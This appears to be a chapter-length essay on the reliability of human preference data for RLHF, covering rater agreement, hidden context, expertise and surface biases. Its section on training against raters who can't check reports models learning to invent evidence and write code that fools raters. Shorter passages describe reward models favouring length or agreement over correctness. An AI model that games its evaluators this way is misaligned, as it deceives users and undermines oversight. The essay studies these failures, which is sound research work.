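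Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published a simple way to count cycles in 1940. Suppose a rater has compared every pair among n items. If three of the items do not form a cycle, exactly one of them beats the other two. An item with w wins beats both of the others in w(w − 1)/2 groups of three. Subtracting these groups from the total leaves the cycles:

cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all items

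Suppose someone always prefers the bigger prize in Tversky's gambles, except that they choose E over A. Then A and B have three wins each, C has two, and D and E have one each. There are 10 groups of three gambles. In 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7 of them, one gamble beats the other two, so the remaining three are cycles. All three cycles contain both A and E.

A person who chose at random would produce 2.5 cycles on average, so three cycles could come from either a firm rule or guessing. Telling which requires repeating the comparisons, because someone who picks E over A nearly every time isn't guessing. Some mistakes also produce no cycles. If the rater had reversed B and C instead of A and E, the choices would still have formed a consistent ranking.

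Even repeated choices can mislead, because their totals can form a cycle when the rater's preferences are consistent on each day. Suppose a rater ranks three answers A, B, C on one day, B, C, A on the next and C, A, B on the third. Over the three days, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober repeated Tversky's gambles with new participants and argued in 2011 that consistent rankings that change over time could explain most people's choices. Three raters who each stick to a different one of these rankings would produce the same totals.

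Preference datasets seldom reveal cycles, because finding one requires the same rater to compare at least three answers to the same prompt in every possible pair. For InstructGPT, the 2022 system that established RLHF for language models, OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, and the developers split each ranking into pairs. A ranking can't contain a cycle, so none could appear in the data, even if the raters would have produced one when comparing the answers pair by pair.

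### What an agreement rate means

Early papers on RLHF for language models reported moderate agreement. The raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, and a separate group who had produced none of it agreed with one another 77.3 percent of the time. In Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, the company's researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63 percent of the time on average.

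Later studies found no better agreement. In 2024, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, put typical agreement between human raters choosing between two answers at about 65 percent. In 2026, the lawyers in JudgmentBench agreed 66.2 percent of the time. Two of the Chinese painting specialists agreed about 69 percent of the time, by a rough conversion of their chance-corrected figure. These numbers come from different tasks, so they don't show a trend. Raters agree less when two answers are close in quality, so a developer should expect less agreement when comparing two good answers than when comparing a good answer with a bad one.

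An agreement rate alone can't show why raters disagree. Suppose every rater has the same standard but slips on 23 percent of choices. Two raters will agree when both are right or both slip, which happens 0.77² + 0.23² = 65 percent of the time. Now suppose nobody slips, but 77 percent of raters hold one standard and 23 percent hold the opposite one. Two raters picked at random will again agree 65 percent of the time.

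Asking raters the same questions again would distinguish between these explanations. Raters who make random errors would match their own earlier choices only 65 percent of the time, whereas those with firm but opposite standards would always match them. A developer who knows only how often raters agree with one another can't tell whether to collect more choices or to stop treating the raters as one group.

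### Specialists who could not agree on treatment

MYCIN's builders ran into this problem when they evaluated their program. In two early trials, specialists approved about 75 percent of its advice. The builders had hoped for 90 percent, but they did not know how a human specialist would score, and the judges knew that the advice came from a computer.

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues removed both problems. They chose ten difficult cases of meningitis and collected ten prescriptions for each. One came from MYCIN, five from members of the Stanford infectious disease faculty, three from less experienced people (a research fellow, a resident and a medical student), and one from the doctors who had treated the patient. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged every prescription without knowing who had written it or that one of the prescribers was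 a program.

The specialists found 65 percent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, the highest score. The five faculty members averaged 55.5 percent and the student got 30 percent. The specialists could therefore tell a student's work from a professor's, but no prescriber came close to satisfying all of them. In one case, four specialists prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four added a second drug and rejected MYCIN's choice.

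*The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter in the MYCIN builders' account of the project, reports Reed Letsinger's finding that two specialists agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59 percent of the time. They would have agreed about 50 percent of the time if they had approved prescriptions at random at their overall rate of 53.5 percent.

Letsinger found that a few unusual cases or prescribers accounted for little of the disagreement. The specialists did not divide neatly into schools of thought, although there were slight signs of two groups. He also found almost no relationship between how similar two specialists were in strictness and how often they agreed.

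Asking which of two prescriptions is better removes differences in strictness, because two people can draw the line for "acceptable" in different places and still rank the prescriptions in the same order. If strictness had caused the disagreement, comparisons would have eliminated it. Letsinger's measure was crude, but it suggests that these specialists would have disagreed about the ranking too.

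The specialists visibly contradicted themselves much less often than they disagreed with one another. Letsinger found 37 clear contradictions among the 800 judgments. In 15, a specialist rejected a treatment identical to the one they had recommended, and in the other 22, a specialist gave different verdicts on identical treatments. The builders suspected that the specialists had sometimes reacted to the dose, which they were supposed to ignore. The true rate must be higher, because the check worked only where the same treatment appeared more than once. The specialists also saw all ten prescriptions for a case together, which made it easier to be consistent. Even so, different standards seem to be a bigger part of the problem here than carelessness.

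A story from a British software company, however, suggests that experts can agree. D'Agapeyeff, in *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, describes a weekend when 18 general practitioners recorded how they diagnose four routine but not trivial conditions. The doctors concluded that they could agree on draft sets of rules once they concentrated on writing explicit ones. D'Agapeyeff adds that the widespread assumption that experts would differ was based on almost no experience, and that groups of experts later worked well together when they reviewed individual rules.

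If this is right, raters sometimes disagree because they have never discussed their standards, and putting those standards into words can reduce the disagreement. But the doctors' drafts were "far from complete", and they may have agreed partly by leaving out what they disputed. D'Agapeyeff does not report testing whether they then diagnosed the same patients the same way. His own company ran the weekend, and he calls the evidence for the success of its systems mainly anecdotal. The conditions were also routine, whereas Yu and colleagues chose difficult cases and thought ordinary ones would have produced more consensus.

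### What pooling removes

Developers can reply that they don't need reliable individuals, because random errors cancel out when they pool many choices. This is a good reply, within limits. Averaging out errors is how Goldberg's models of clinicians could outdo the clinicians. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved a version of the claim for reward models in *Distributional Preference Learning*. If the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, a reward model trained on enough comparisons will rank the answers by their average value to the raters.

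Pooling can also deal with raters who have no opinion, provided they choose at random. Their choices then split evenly, and the reward model gives the two answers equal scores, as it should. But people without a firm opinion may all respond to the same irrelevant detail.

Ghafouri and colleagues' reworded prompts illustrate both possibilities. One pair asked how to find weaknesses in an app by taking it apart. About 22 percent of raters scored the two versions more than 30 points apart, but some moved up and others down, and the averages were almost identical at 48.2 and 49.3. The other pair asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. A similar share of raters moved by more than 30 points, but this time the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. Adding more raters would have made that difference more certain. (The two reactor prompts may not be quite equivalent, since only the first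 mentions ignoring alarms, so some of the drop may be reasonable.)

Pooling does not remove cycles that come from a rule people follow consistently, as in Tversky's experiment. When raters have different standards, pooling only measures more precisely which standard has more supporters.

### One score for a divided group

Suppose 60 percent of raters always prefer short answers, 40 percent always prefer long ones, and nobody makes mistakes. The reward model is given only the prompt and the answers, not the rater's identity, so it learns that short answers win 60 percent of the time. In the Bradley–Terry formula, that corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405 in favour of short answers.

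A system trained to get the highest score will then give everyone short answers, because they always score higher, even if only slightly. In practice, developers usually add a penalty for departing from the system's original behaviour, but this may reduce the effect only slightly. If the system began with equal numbers of short and long answers and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a short answer by exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58, so the system would give short answers 98 percent of the time.

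If the system gave short answers at random 60 percent of the time, to match the share of raters who preferred them, only 52 percent of users would get the length they wanted (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60 percent if everyone got short answers. Doing better than 60 percent requires information about what each user wants.

Comparisons also don't measure how much people care. If 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, most will choose short answers. But a long answer might cause 1 unit of annoyance to each person who prefers short ones, and a short answer 5 units to each person who prefers long ones. Giving everyone short answers would then cause an average of 2 units of annoyance per person, and giving everyone long answers only 0.6. People would make the same choices if the 1 and the 5 were swapped.

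Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more serious example of the same problem, in which an AI assistant helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a US programme for students from poorer families. The reward model therefore learns to give low scores to answers that include this information, and poorer students don't get advice they need to work out how to pay for college.

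The researchers call anything that affects a choice but is invisible to the reward model "hidden context". In their example, it is the student's income. They proved that a reward model that learns from such data ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which is the average share of raters who prefer an answer to each of the alternatives. (The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair equally likely to come up.)

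The Borda count can rank another answer above the one most raters prefer. Suppose the example also includes a medium-length answer, and 60 percent of raters rank the answers short, medium, long, while 40 percent rank them medium, long, short. The short answer wins 60 percent of its comparisons with each of the others. The medium answer wins 40 percent against the short one but 100 percent against the long one, for an average of 70 percent. The reward model therefore scores the medium answer highest, although most raters prefer the short one. Without the long answer, the short one would have come first, so the winner can depend on which other answers are in the dataset.

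No algorithm can fully solve this problem from the choices alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that every method that learns from comparisons with hidden context fails in some cases to rank the answers by their average value, even with unlimited data.

A developer can at least detect that the data leave out something that affected raters' choices. The researchers built a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. They tested it on Anthropic's 2022 data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The model was not given the criterion behind each choice. On a scale where 1 would mean that the answers explain all the variation in scores, one version reached 0.89 on the helpfulness choices and 0.77 on the harmlessness choices, but only 0.53 on the two combined.

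The ranges also helped reward models avoid favouring harmful answers. The researchers tested the models on prompts designed to trick an AI system into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25 percent of the time. A model that judged each answer by the low end of its range did so 13 percent of the time, and was almost as good at recognising helpful answers. But careless raters and raters with opposite standards can both produce a wide range, so the cause cannot be identified from the range alone.

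Disagreement between raters can be hard to trace to particular groups. In PluriHarms, raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2 percent of the variation in harm scores, or 7 percent when Li and colleagues allowed for combinations of traits. A developer who gave raters a short questionnaire about these traits would therefore have learned little about how a particular person would judge a prompt.

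Pitis and colleagues suggest stating the missing context instead. If one rater imagines a student asking why the sky is blue and another imagines a five-year-old, the first may prefer a scientific explanation and the second a simple one, even if they would agree about each reader. To test whether reward models can use this information, they had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which the better answer depends entirely on the stated context. An existing reward model picked the right answer 87 percent of the time with the context and 51 percent of the time without it, which is no better than guessing. The examples were artificial, so they don't show how much real disagreement would disappear if raters knew who was asking. Someone also has to write the context, which puts part of the standard into words.

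## What is a comparison worth when the rater lacks the expertise?

Expert-system builders looked for recognised specialists. Feigenbaum's group worked with a lung physiologist, and Shapiro relied on a former Scottish chess champion to find his program's mistakes. AI developers have since often used whoever was available. Most of Christiano and colleagues' raters were contractors who didn't know the system. Wen, Zhong and colleagues observed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that companies often rely on feedback from untrained, anonymous users who may spend only a minute on a judgment.

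A comparison can reflect tacit knowledge only if the rater has some. A lawyer's unexplained choice between two contracts may reflect years of practice, while the same choice from someone who has never read a contract reflects whatever that person happened to notice. The reward model receives identical data in both cases. The argument for using non-expert raters is that people can recognise a good answer even when they could not produce it.

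### When recognising is easier than producing

For some tasks, raters can judge a result without the expertise to produce it, because they can see everything they need. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 works. Similarly, raters didn't have to be gymnasts or roboticists to see whether Christiano and colleagues' simulated robot had done a backflip.

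Other faults are hard to notice. A legal memo may omit the court decision that settles the question, and a reader who has never heard of that decision will think the memo is complete. A program may run correctly until someone gives it an empty list. A rater who couldn't write the program could still find that fault, but would need to think of trying an empty list and have time to do it.

Comparing two answers helps a little. If they contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so the rater knows to look for an error. But the contradiction doesn't show which one is wrong, and if both memos omit the decision, there is no contradiction. Shared omissions are probably common in RLHF, because both answers often come from the same AI system.

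Recognising good work may take a long time even when it is easier than producing it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on work from 44 occupations, such as law, nursing and engineering. The tasks took professionals about seven hours on average, and other professionals then spent more than an hour on each comparison of the finished work. Judging the work was several times faster than doing it would have been, but it still took far more time and expertise than a one-minute comparison by a non-expert.

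### Training against raters who can't check

A rater who misses errors does limited damage when judging a fixed set of answers. RLHF makes the problem worse because it trains the system to produce more of whatever raters approve, and raters who miss an error will approve the answer as readily as a correct one.

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice, using two language models that were small by the standards of 2024. One answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,800 words) by choosing between two possible answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs for set problems. The researchers knew which outputs were correct. Several people without a time limit had settled the answers to the reading questions, and a program counted as correct if it passed a set of automatic tests, 34 on average.

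They trained two versions of the reading model. One used a reward model trained on people's evaluations of similar answers and arguments. The other used a reward model trained on pairwise choices from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two AI systems. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they imitated the raters instead. Raters in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the official set.

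New raters then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes for each reading question. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own test cases.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
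|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in raters' approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training made the outputs barely more correct, although raters approved more of them. In the first column, the raters ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than a coin toss.

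The trained reading model was better than the original at inventing evidence and keeping its argument consistent. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which exposed the error. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so raters relied more on their own tests, and its wrong programs could pass all of them. The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater tried. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8 percent of the official ones, while the original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent of the official tests.

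The raters took at least as much care as before, spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks, and their wrong outputs misled raters far less often. The problem therefore came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

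This is good evidence that training can exploit what raters fail to check, but it is weaker evidence about expertise. The raters lacked time more than knowledge, since they had three minutes and an ordinary reader would need about fifteen for one of the passages. Wen and colleagues did not vary the raters' skill, and they asked raters to judge one output at a time instead of choosing between two. A second answer arguing the opposite case might have exposed some of the invented evidence. Today's AI systems are far more capable than those two models and make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, but their mistakes on harder work may take more expertise to find.

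### What recruiting experts achieves

The obvious remedy is to choose raters who have the expertise. Patwardhan and colleagues required candidates to have at least four years of experience in the occupation and to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. The professionals who wrote the tasks averaged 14 years of experience. The graders came from the relevant occupation, saw the work without labels and wrote detailed justifications for their rankings.

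The professionals agreed with one another 71 percent of the time. That is no higher than the rate among the contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT, about 73 to 77 percent, though the tasks were too different for a close comparison. An automated grader trained to imitate the professionals matched their judgments 66 percent of the time, almost as often as they agreed with one another.

Expertise may improve judgments without raising agreement between raters. Two amateurs who believe the same confidently stated error will agree, while two specialists who notice different flaws may not. Experience also doesn't guarantee a better score against a fixed standard. In JudgmentBench, the most senior lawyers matched the intended order less often than some less senior lawyers did. GDPval can't show whether comparisons capture tacit knowledge, because it excludes tasks that require a lot of it.

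Choosing which research to pursue, a skill researchers often call "taste", probably requires tacit knowledge. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a test of this skill from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. They estimated that experienced researchers would match the expert labels 77 percent of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60 percent of the time, and the other models did no better than chance. Fable 5 reached 60 percent only at its maximum reasoning effort and scored 48 percent at low effort.

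The 77 percent figure applies to a carefully selected set of pairs. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 using a rubric, then discussed their disagreements in twos and revised their scores. The preferences in the test therefore come from scores, not from direct choices between proposals.

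Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair only 53 percent of the time, about what guessing would give. Discussion didn't help overall, since agreement with researchers outside the discussion was 49 percent afterwards. It did seem to help when a researcher reported strong confidence, with agreement rising from 59 percent to 68 percent. Among those confident judgments after discussion, agreement was 83 percent for pairs with scores at least two points apart, but there were fewer than 20 such pairs. Including pairs of proposals that answered different questions brought the total to 92 pairs, with 77 percent agreement.

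These experts seem to have had real knowledge about some pairs but very little about most, and their confidence helped show which pairs they knew about. Recording only A or B would have discarded that information.

From the recorded discussions, Baig and colleagues attributed 17 percent of disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9 percent to one not knowing about relevant earlier work. More time or reading might have fixed those. They attributed another 23 percent to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21 percent to different views about how much importance, tractability and novelty should count. A developer can't remove that last kind of disagreement by hiring people who know more.

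The researchers also had only about ten minutes per proposal, with 90 minutes to score all 15 and an hour to discuss them. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion. The objection seems fair, since the professionals in GDPval took over an hour for a single comparison.

A low score on such a test shows that an AI model disagrees with experts, not necessarily that it is wrong. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) avoided this problem by measuring results. The AI model designed a series of experiments on a fixed research problem, a separate coding agent ran them, and the score depended on how much progress the model made with limited computing time. Across eight tasks, the best human attempt needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95 percent confidence interval, 1.15 to 4.37).

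The findings don't conflict, because designing experiments for a given problem is a different skill from choosing the problem, and Opus 5.5 was not among the models in the TASTE results. But if Sherburn had scored the models by how often experts liked their experiments, a model that outdid the experts might have scored lower for it. When developers can measure results, they don't need expert preferences as a substitute. Preferences matter most when results come late or never, which is also when it is hardest to check whether the experts are right.

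### What the rater believes about the system

A rater can know the subject well and still give bad advice about a machine. Suppose a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The short road is the better choice only for a good driver. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that the rater's choice between clips of the two roads will depend on how well the rater thinks the car drives.

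They give a simple version with numbers. The safe option is worth 0. The risky option leads to a second decision, which gains 10 if the system gets it right and loses 10 if it doesn't. If the system gets it right with probability p, the risky option is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

A rater who believes that p is 0.8 values the risky option at 6 and prefers it. If the trained system gets the second decision right only 40 percent of the time, the option is worth −2, and the rater has taught the system to do something harmful. The rater fully understood the task and the stakes but overestimated how often the system would get the second decision right.

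To find out whether people's beliefs affect their choices, the researchers showed online participants 15 pairs of driving clips. All the driving was legal, but one clip in each pair showed faster driving and the other more cautious driving. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Each group had 46 people after the researchers removed those who failed attention checks and a few others to make the groups equal. The researchers counted only answers given with extreme confidence.

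People who had seen the crash favoured caution more than people who had seen good driving, but the effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who had seen the crash would favour caution more about two-thirds of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The crash may have made people think about accidents in general without changing their opinion of this car, although they did rate its driving lower in their written comments.

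It is also unclear how much training would improve if raters had accurate beliefs about what a system can do. In a simulation, Dandekar and colleagues trained a system to cross a grid with cliffs on it while some of its moves were random. When half its moves were random, it scored −7.36 if the simulated rater knew this and −8.45 if the rater assumed perfect control. But when only a tenth were random, it scored higher if the rater wrongly assumed perfect control (3.11 against 1.47). These results don't establish that telling raters what a system can't do will always help, though it seems sensible.

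### A written rule in place of expertise

Hatcheries need to separate male and female chicks soon after they hatch, but the sexes look almost identical. Professional chick sexers can sort about 1,000 an hour with over 98 percent accuracy, each time glancing for less than half a second at a pinhead-sized bump inside the chick's vent. Philosophers and psychologists often use them as an example of tacit knowledge. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that the sexers claim to have no idea, in many cases, how they decide.

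Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, found that much of the skill could fit on a sheet of paper. They interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the part that mattered in each of 18 pictures. Once they knew where to look, they saw that the bump he had circled was convex in males and flat or concave in females. They sketched the shapes, and Carlson agreed that this was the distinction. Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", but none of those interviewed remembered seeing a simple diagram during training. They had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked the results.

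The researchers then showed the pictures to students and faculty members who knew nothing about chicks. These novices got 60.5 percent right. After about a minute with an instruction sheet that told them where to look and what shape to look for, they got 84 percent right. Sixteen others who repeated the test without the sheet fell from 59 to 54 percent. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years in the job, scored 72 percent on the same pictures.

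The novices did not become better chick sexers than the professionals. The pictures included an unusual number of rare and difficult types, and a professional with a live bird can press on the bump to see its shape more clearly. Weighting the pictures by how common each type is raises the professionals' score to 84 percent and the instructed novices' to 90. The researchers also derived the rule from the same 18 pictures they used in the test, so it might work less well on new ones. Still, the novices had begun to judge like experts. The correlation between their accuracy and the professionals' across the pictures rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

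Adding more novices would not have produced the same result. Before they saw the sheet, the novices tended to call a chick male if the bump was prominent, which is partly right but fails on males with small bumps and females with large ones. The group without the sheet found largely the same pictures difficult both times, with a correlation of 0.87. Because the novices shared this error, a reward model trained on thousands of their judgments would have learned to classify chicks with large bumps as male with high confidence.

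This is an argument for developers who can't afford specialist raters to have one specialist help write instructions, then give them to many ordinary raters. Instructions worked here because a single visible feature settled most cases, and because hatcheries could check a doubtful bird's sex by cutting it open. The researchers suspected that the simple rule was not enough for the rarest types, which sexers seemed to learn one by one. The professionals said they had needed about two and a half months to reach 95 percent accuracy, and then more than three years to reach their best, which averaged 99.4 percent.

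## Can a considered choice be told apart from a reaction to length, tone or formatting?

Before they saw the instruction sheet, the novice chick sexers tended to judge the bump by its size, although its shape was what mattered. Their answers didn't show which they had used. Choices between two AI answers have the same limitation. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) write in *From Constitutions to Control* that preference labels show which answer someone preferred "but not why". A rater may choose A after finding a mistake in B, or because A was longer or friendlier, or had more headings.

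### When two reasons produce the same choice

Suppose 100 pairs of answers each contain one correct answer and one wrong one, and the correct answer is longer in 90 of them. One rater judges only correctness and never makes a mistake. Another always picks the longer answer. They make the same choice in those 90 pairs, so only the other 10 can be used to tell the raters apart.

A routine check on raters could easily miss the difference between a considered choice and a reaction to length. If a developer tests raters on 100 pairs with known correct answers, and the longer answer is correct in 90 of them, a rater who looks only at length scores 90 percent. Another rater, who reads every answer properly but gets 15 percent of the pairs wrong, scores 85 percent and looks worse. In the 10 pairs where the shorter answer is correct, the length rater gets none right and the careful reader should get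 eight or nine, but the developer will examine those pairs separately only if they already suspect length. Even then, 10 pairs is a small sample, and someone guessing at random would get at least seven right 17 percent of the time.

Collecting 1,000 pairs of the same kind would give about 100 that separate the two reasons. If the correct answer were always longer, no number of pairs would help. The 10 pairs also test only for length. If the correct answer sounds more confident in all 100 pairs, a rater who responds to confidence makes the same choices as one who checks the facts.

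A reward model that had learned to reward length instead of correctness would still predict most choices between answers like these. This becomes a problem when a developer trains an AI system to score well on the reward model, because the system can make its answers longer without making them more correct.

### What the choices leave open

Comparisons never set a zero point for the scores. Raters normally compare two answers to the same prompt, so each prompt's scores can also have their own added constant, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*. If two poems score 5 and 4, and two answers to a tax question score 2 and 0, adding 10 to both tax scores changes none of the predicted choices. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether the better tax answer is a better piece of work than the better poem.

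This does little harm, because a system answering a tax question chooses only among answers to that question. The distance between scores matters more. Suppose a system starts out equally likely to give either of two answers, and the penalty for departing from its original behaviour has a weight of 0.2. If the scores differ by 0.4, training leads it to give the higher-scoring answer 88 percent of the time, and if they differ by 0.8, 98 percent of the time. Two reward models that rank every pair identically can therefore produce systems that behave differently.

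We can recover the reasons behind raters' choices only if the features that might explain those choices vary separately across the pairs. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, use the term "measurable preferences" for the ways a dataset's paired answers differ. If the two answers in each pair always reflect the same values, whether secular or traditional, the choices can't reveal which values the raters prefer.

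Raters for two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, were given the same instruction to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM's answers came from 21 AI models, and its pairs differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with a sensitive question. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, so the answers differ more in what they recommend. How the answers are generated therefore determines, often unintentionally, which of the raters' standards can show up in the data.

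### Robots that learned the wrong reason

Experiments with simulated robots give the clearest demonstration that a reward can fit the choices and still be wrong. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, had a program compare recordings of the robots using a known formula for how well each had done. They trained a small neural network on 52,326 of these comparisons, then trained new robots to score well on the network's reward.

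| Task | New choices the learned reward predicted | Success of robots trained on the learned reward | Success of robots trained on the true formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the spoon almost always approached the patient's mouth from the front. If positions in front of the mouth are positive and positions behind it are negative, a spoon that moves from 10 centimetres to 2 gets closer to the mouth, and its position also becomes a smaller number. The network learned to reward the smaller number, so it scored a spoon at −10, behind the patient's head, better than one at the mouth.

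The robot that was supposed to reach a target instead folded its arm and spun very fast. Successful movements in the recordings had been slightly faster on average, and the network had learned to score speed highly. It scored the spinning robot 45.0 and a properly trained one 3.4, so the failure was in the reward, not in the training that followed.

Removing irrelevant measurements, such as joint speeds, helped a lot in the reaching task. It didn't help with feeding, because the spoon's position was relevant and the network had used it wrongly. Mistakes in the choices made the robots perform worse but barely affected how well the reward predicted new choices. Larger networks did not reliably help.

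Scratching was the hardest task. The reward failed even with more data, perfect choices, a larger network and every measurement it needed. Performance improved drastically when Tien and colleagues added one input that recorded whether the robot had successfully scratched. The network could in principle have worked this out from the other measurements, but it didn't, so a person had to specify the criterion.

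These were small networks trained on a fixed set of comparisons. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons as their system's behaviour changed. Doing the same here would probably have exposed these failures quickly, because any rater who saw a spoon behind a patient's head would reject it. Raters would find it much harder to catch a false claim in a confident answer.

### Does a neural network still need named attributes?

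Bloomfield had complained that rule induction left the expert to choose the attributes. A reward model forms its own, and ordinary training selects among them mostly by how well each one predicts the raters' choices. When two attributes predict the choices about equally well, the selection may depend on something nobody intended, such as which is easier to compute. An answer's length, for example, is easier to compute than whether its legal reasoning is sound. Tien and colleagues suspected something similar in the scratching task, where the network seemed to learn patterns in a few measurements and miss a relationship that involved many.

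So people can skip naming attributes before training, but they may have to name them afterwards to find out what the reward model learned. Movva and colleagues tried to automate this step. They converted each answer in a pair into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracted one list from the other. They trained a network to represent each difference with 32 features, of which only about four would apply to any one pair. For each feature, an AI model read five pairs in which it was strong and wrote a short description, such as "uses emojis". A second model checked the description against other pairs. The researchers estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred when length stayed the same.

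They applied this method to seven widely used datasets. The readable features predicted raters' choices with an average score of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An ordinary reward model scored 0.766, so the features achieved about two thirds of its improvement over guessing.

This suggests that much of what ordinary raters prefer can be put into words after the fact, even if no rater could have listed it in advance. Some raters in Community Alignment had explained their choices in writing. Their explanations matched at least one feature that applied to the pair in 60 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent for features that didn't apply. The remaining third of the reward model's advantage could include judgment that nobody can easily describe, or just features the method missed.

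The result is weaker evidence about experts, because the raters were mostly members of the public and the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. They removed these questions because correctness may dominate choices on them, and their method was unlikely to detect correctness.

### What voters respond to

Surface features matter in these datasets. Among users of Chatbot Arena (also known as LMArena), headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, while refusing the user's request lowered it by 31. In Anthropic's 2022 data, expressing uncertainty or deflecting a question lowered it by 14 points. A reward model trained on that data could easily lead a language model never to express uncertainty.

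Preferences for the same feature can vary between datasets. Reddit users liked flippant jokes, while Anthropic's raters disliked them. Raters also differ within a dataset. Most of Community Alignment's raters preferred bullet points to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent had the opposite preference.

Reading the examples can change how an apparent preference is interpreted. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points, although three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the question, so the raters were apparently rejecting irrelevant advice. A reward model that learned to penalise any mention of sustainability would also penalise it where it was relevant.

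Another large set of votes comes from Compar:IA, a website run by the French government where people compare answers from two unnamed AI models. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 French-language votes. Because longer answers tend to have more lists and more bold text, the estimated effect of any one feature depends on which others the analysis includes. When the researchers looked at bold text alone, an answer with one standard deviation more of it had an estimated 56 percent chance of beating an answer from an evenly matched model. That figure fell to 54 percent when they included other formatting, and to 53 percent when they added length and language.

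These effects on a single vote are small. Varied vocabulary had a slightly larger effect, at 54 percent, and it takes some reading to notice. Bold text also mattered much less in conversations where the user had asked more than one question before voting. Perhaps people who spend longer with the answers pay more attention to their content, but users choose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

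Small effects can still change a ranking based on many thousands of votes. After the researchers adjusted for formatting, length and language, 36 of the 116 AI models moved by at least ten places. One model fell by 48 places and another rose by 43.

### What reward models have learned

Researchers noticed early that reward models can learn such biases. According to Lamparth and colleagues, a 2024 paper by Singhal and colleagues found that learned rewards tend to rise with the length of an answer and that systems trained on them become wordy. Sharma and colleagues found that reward models often score an answer that agrees with the user above a correct one.

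Developers have since tried to remove these habits, with mixed results. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a standard ranking. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, they took a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477). A reward model unaffected by length would prefer each of the two correct answers to the wrong one equally often.

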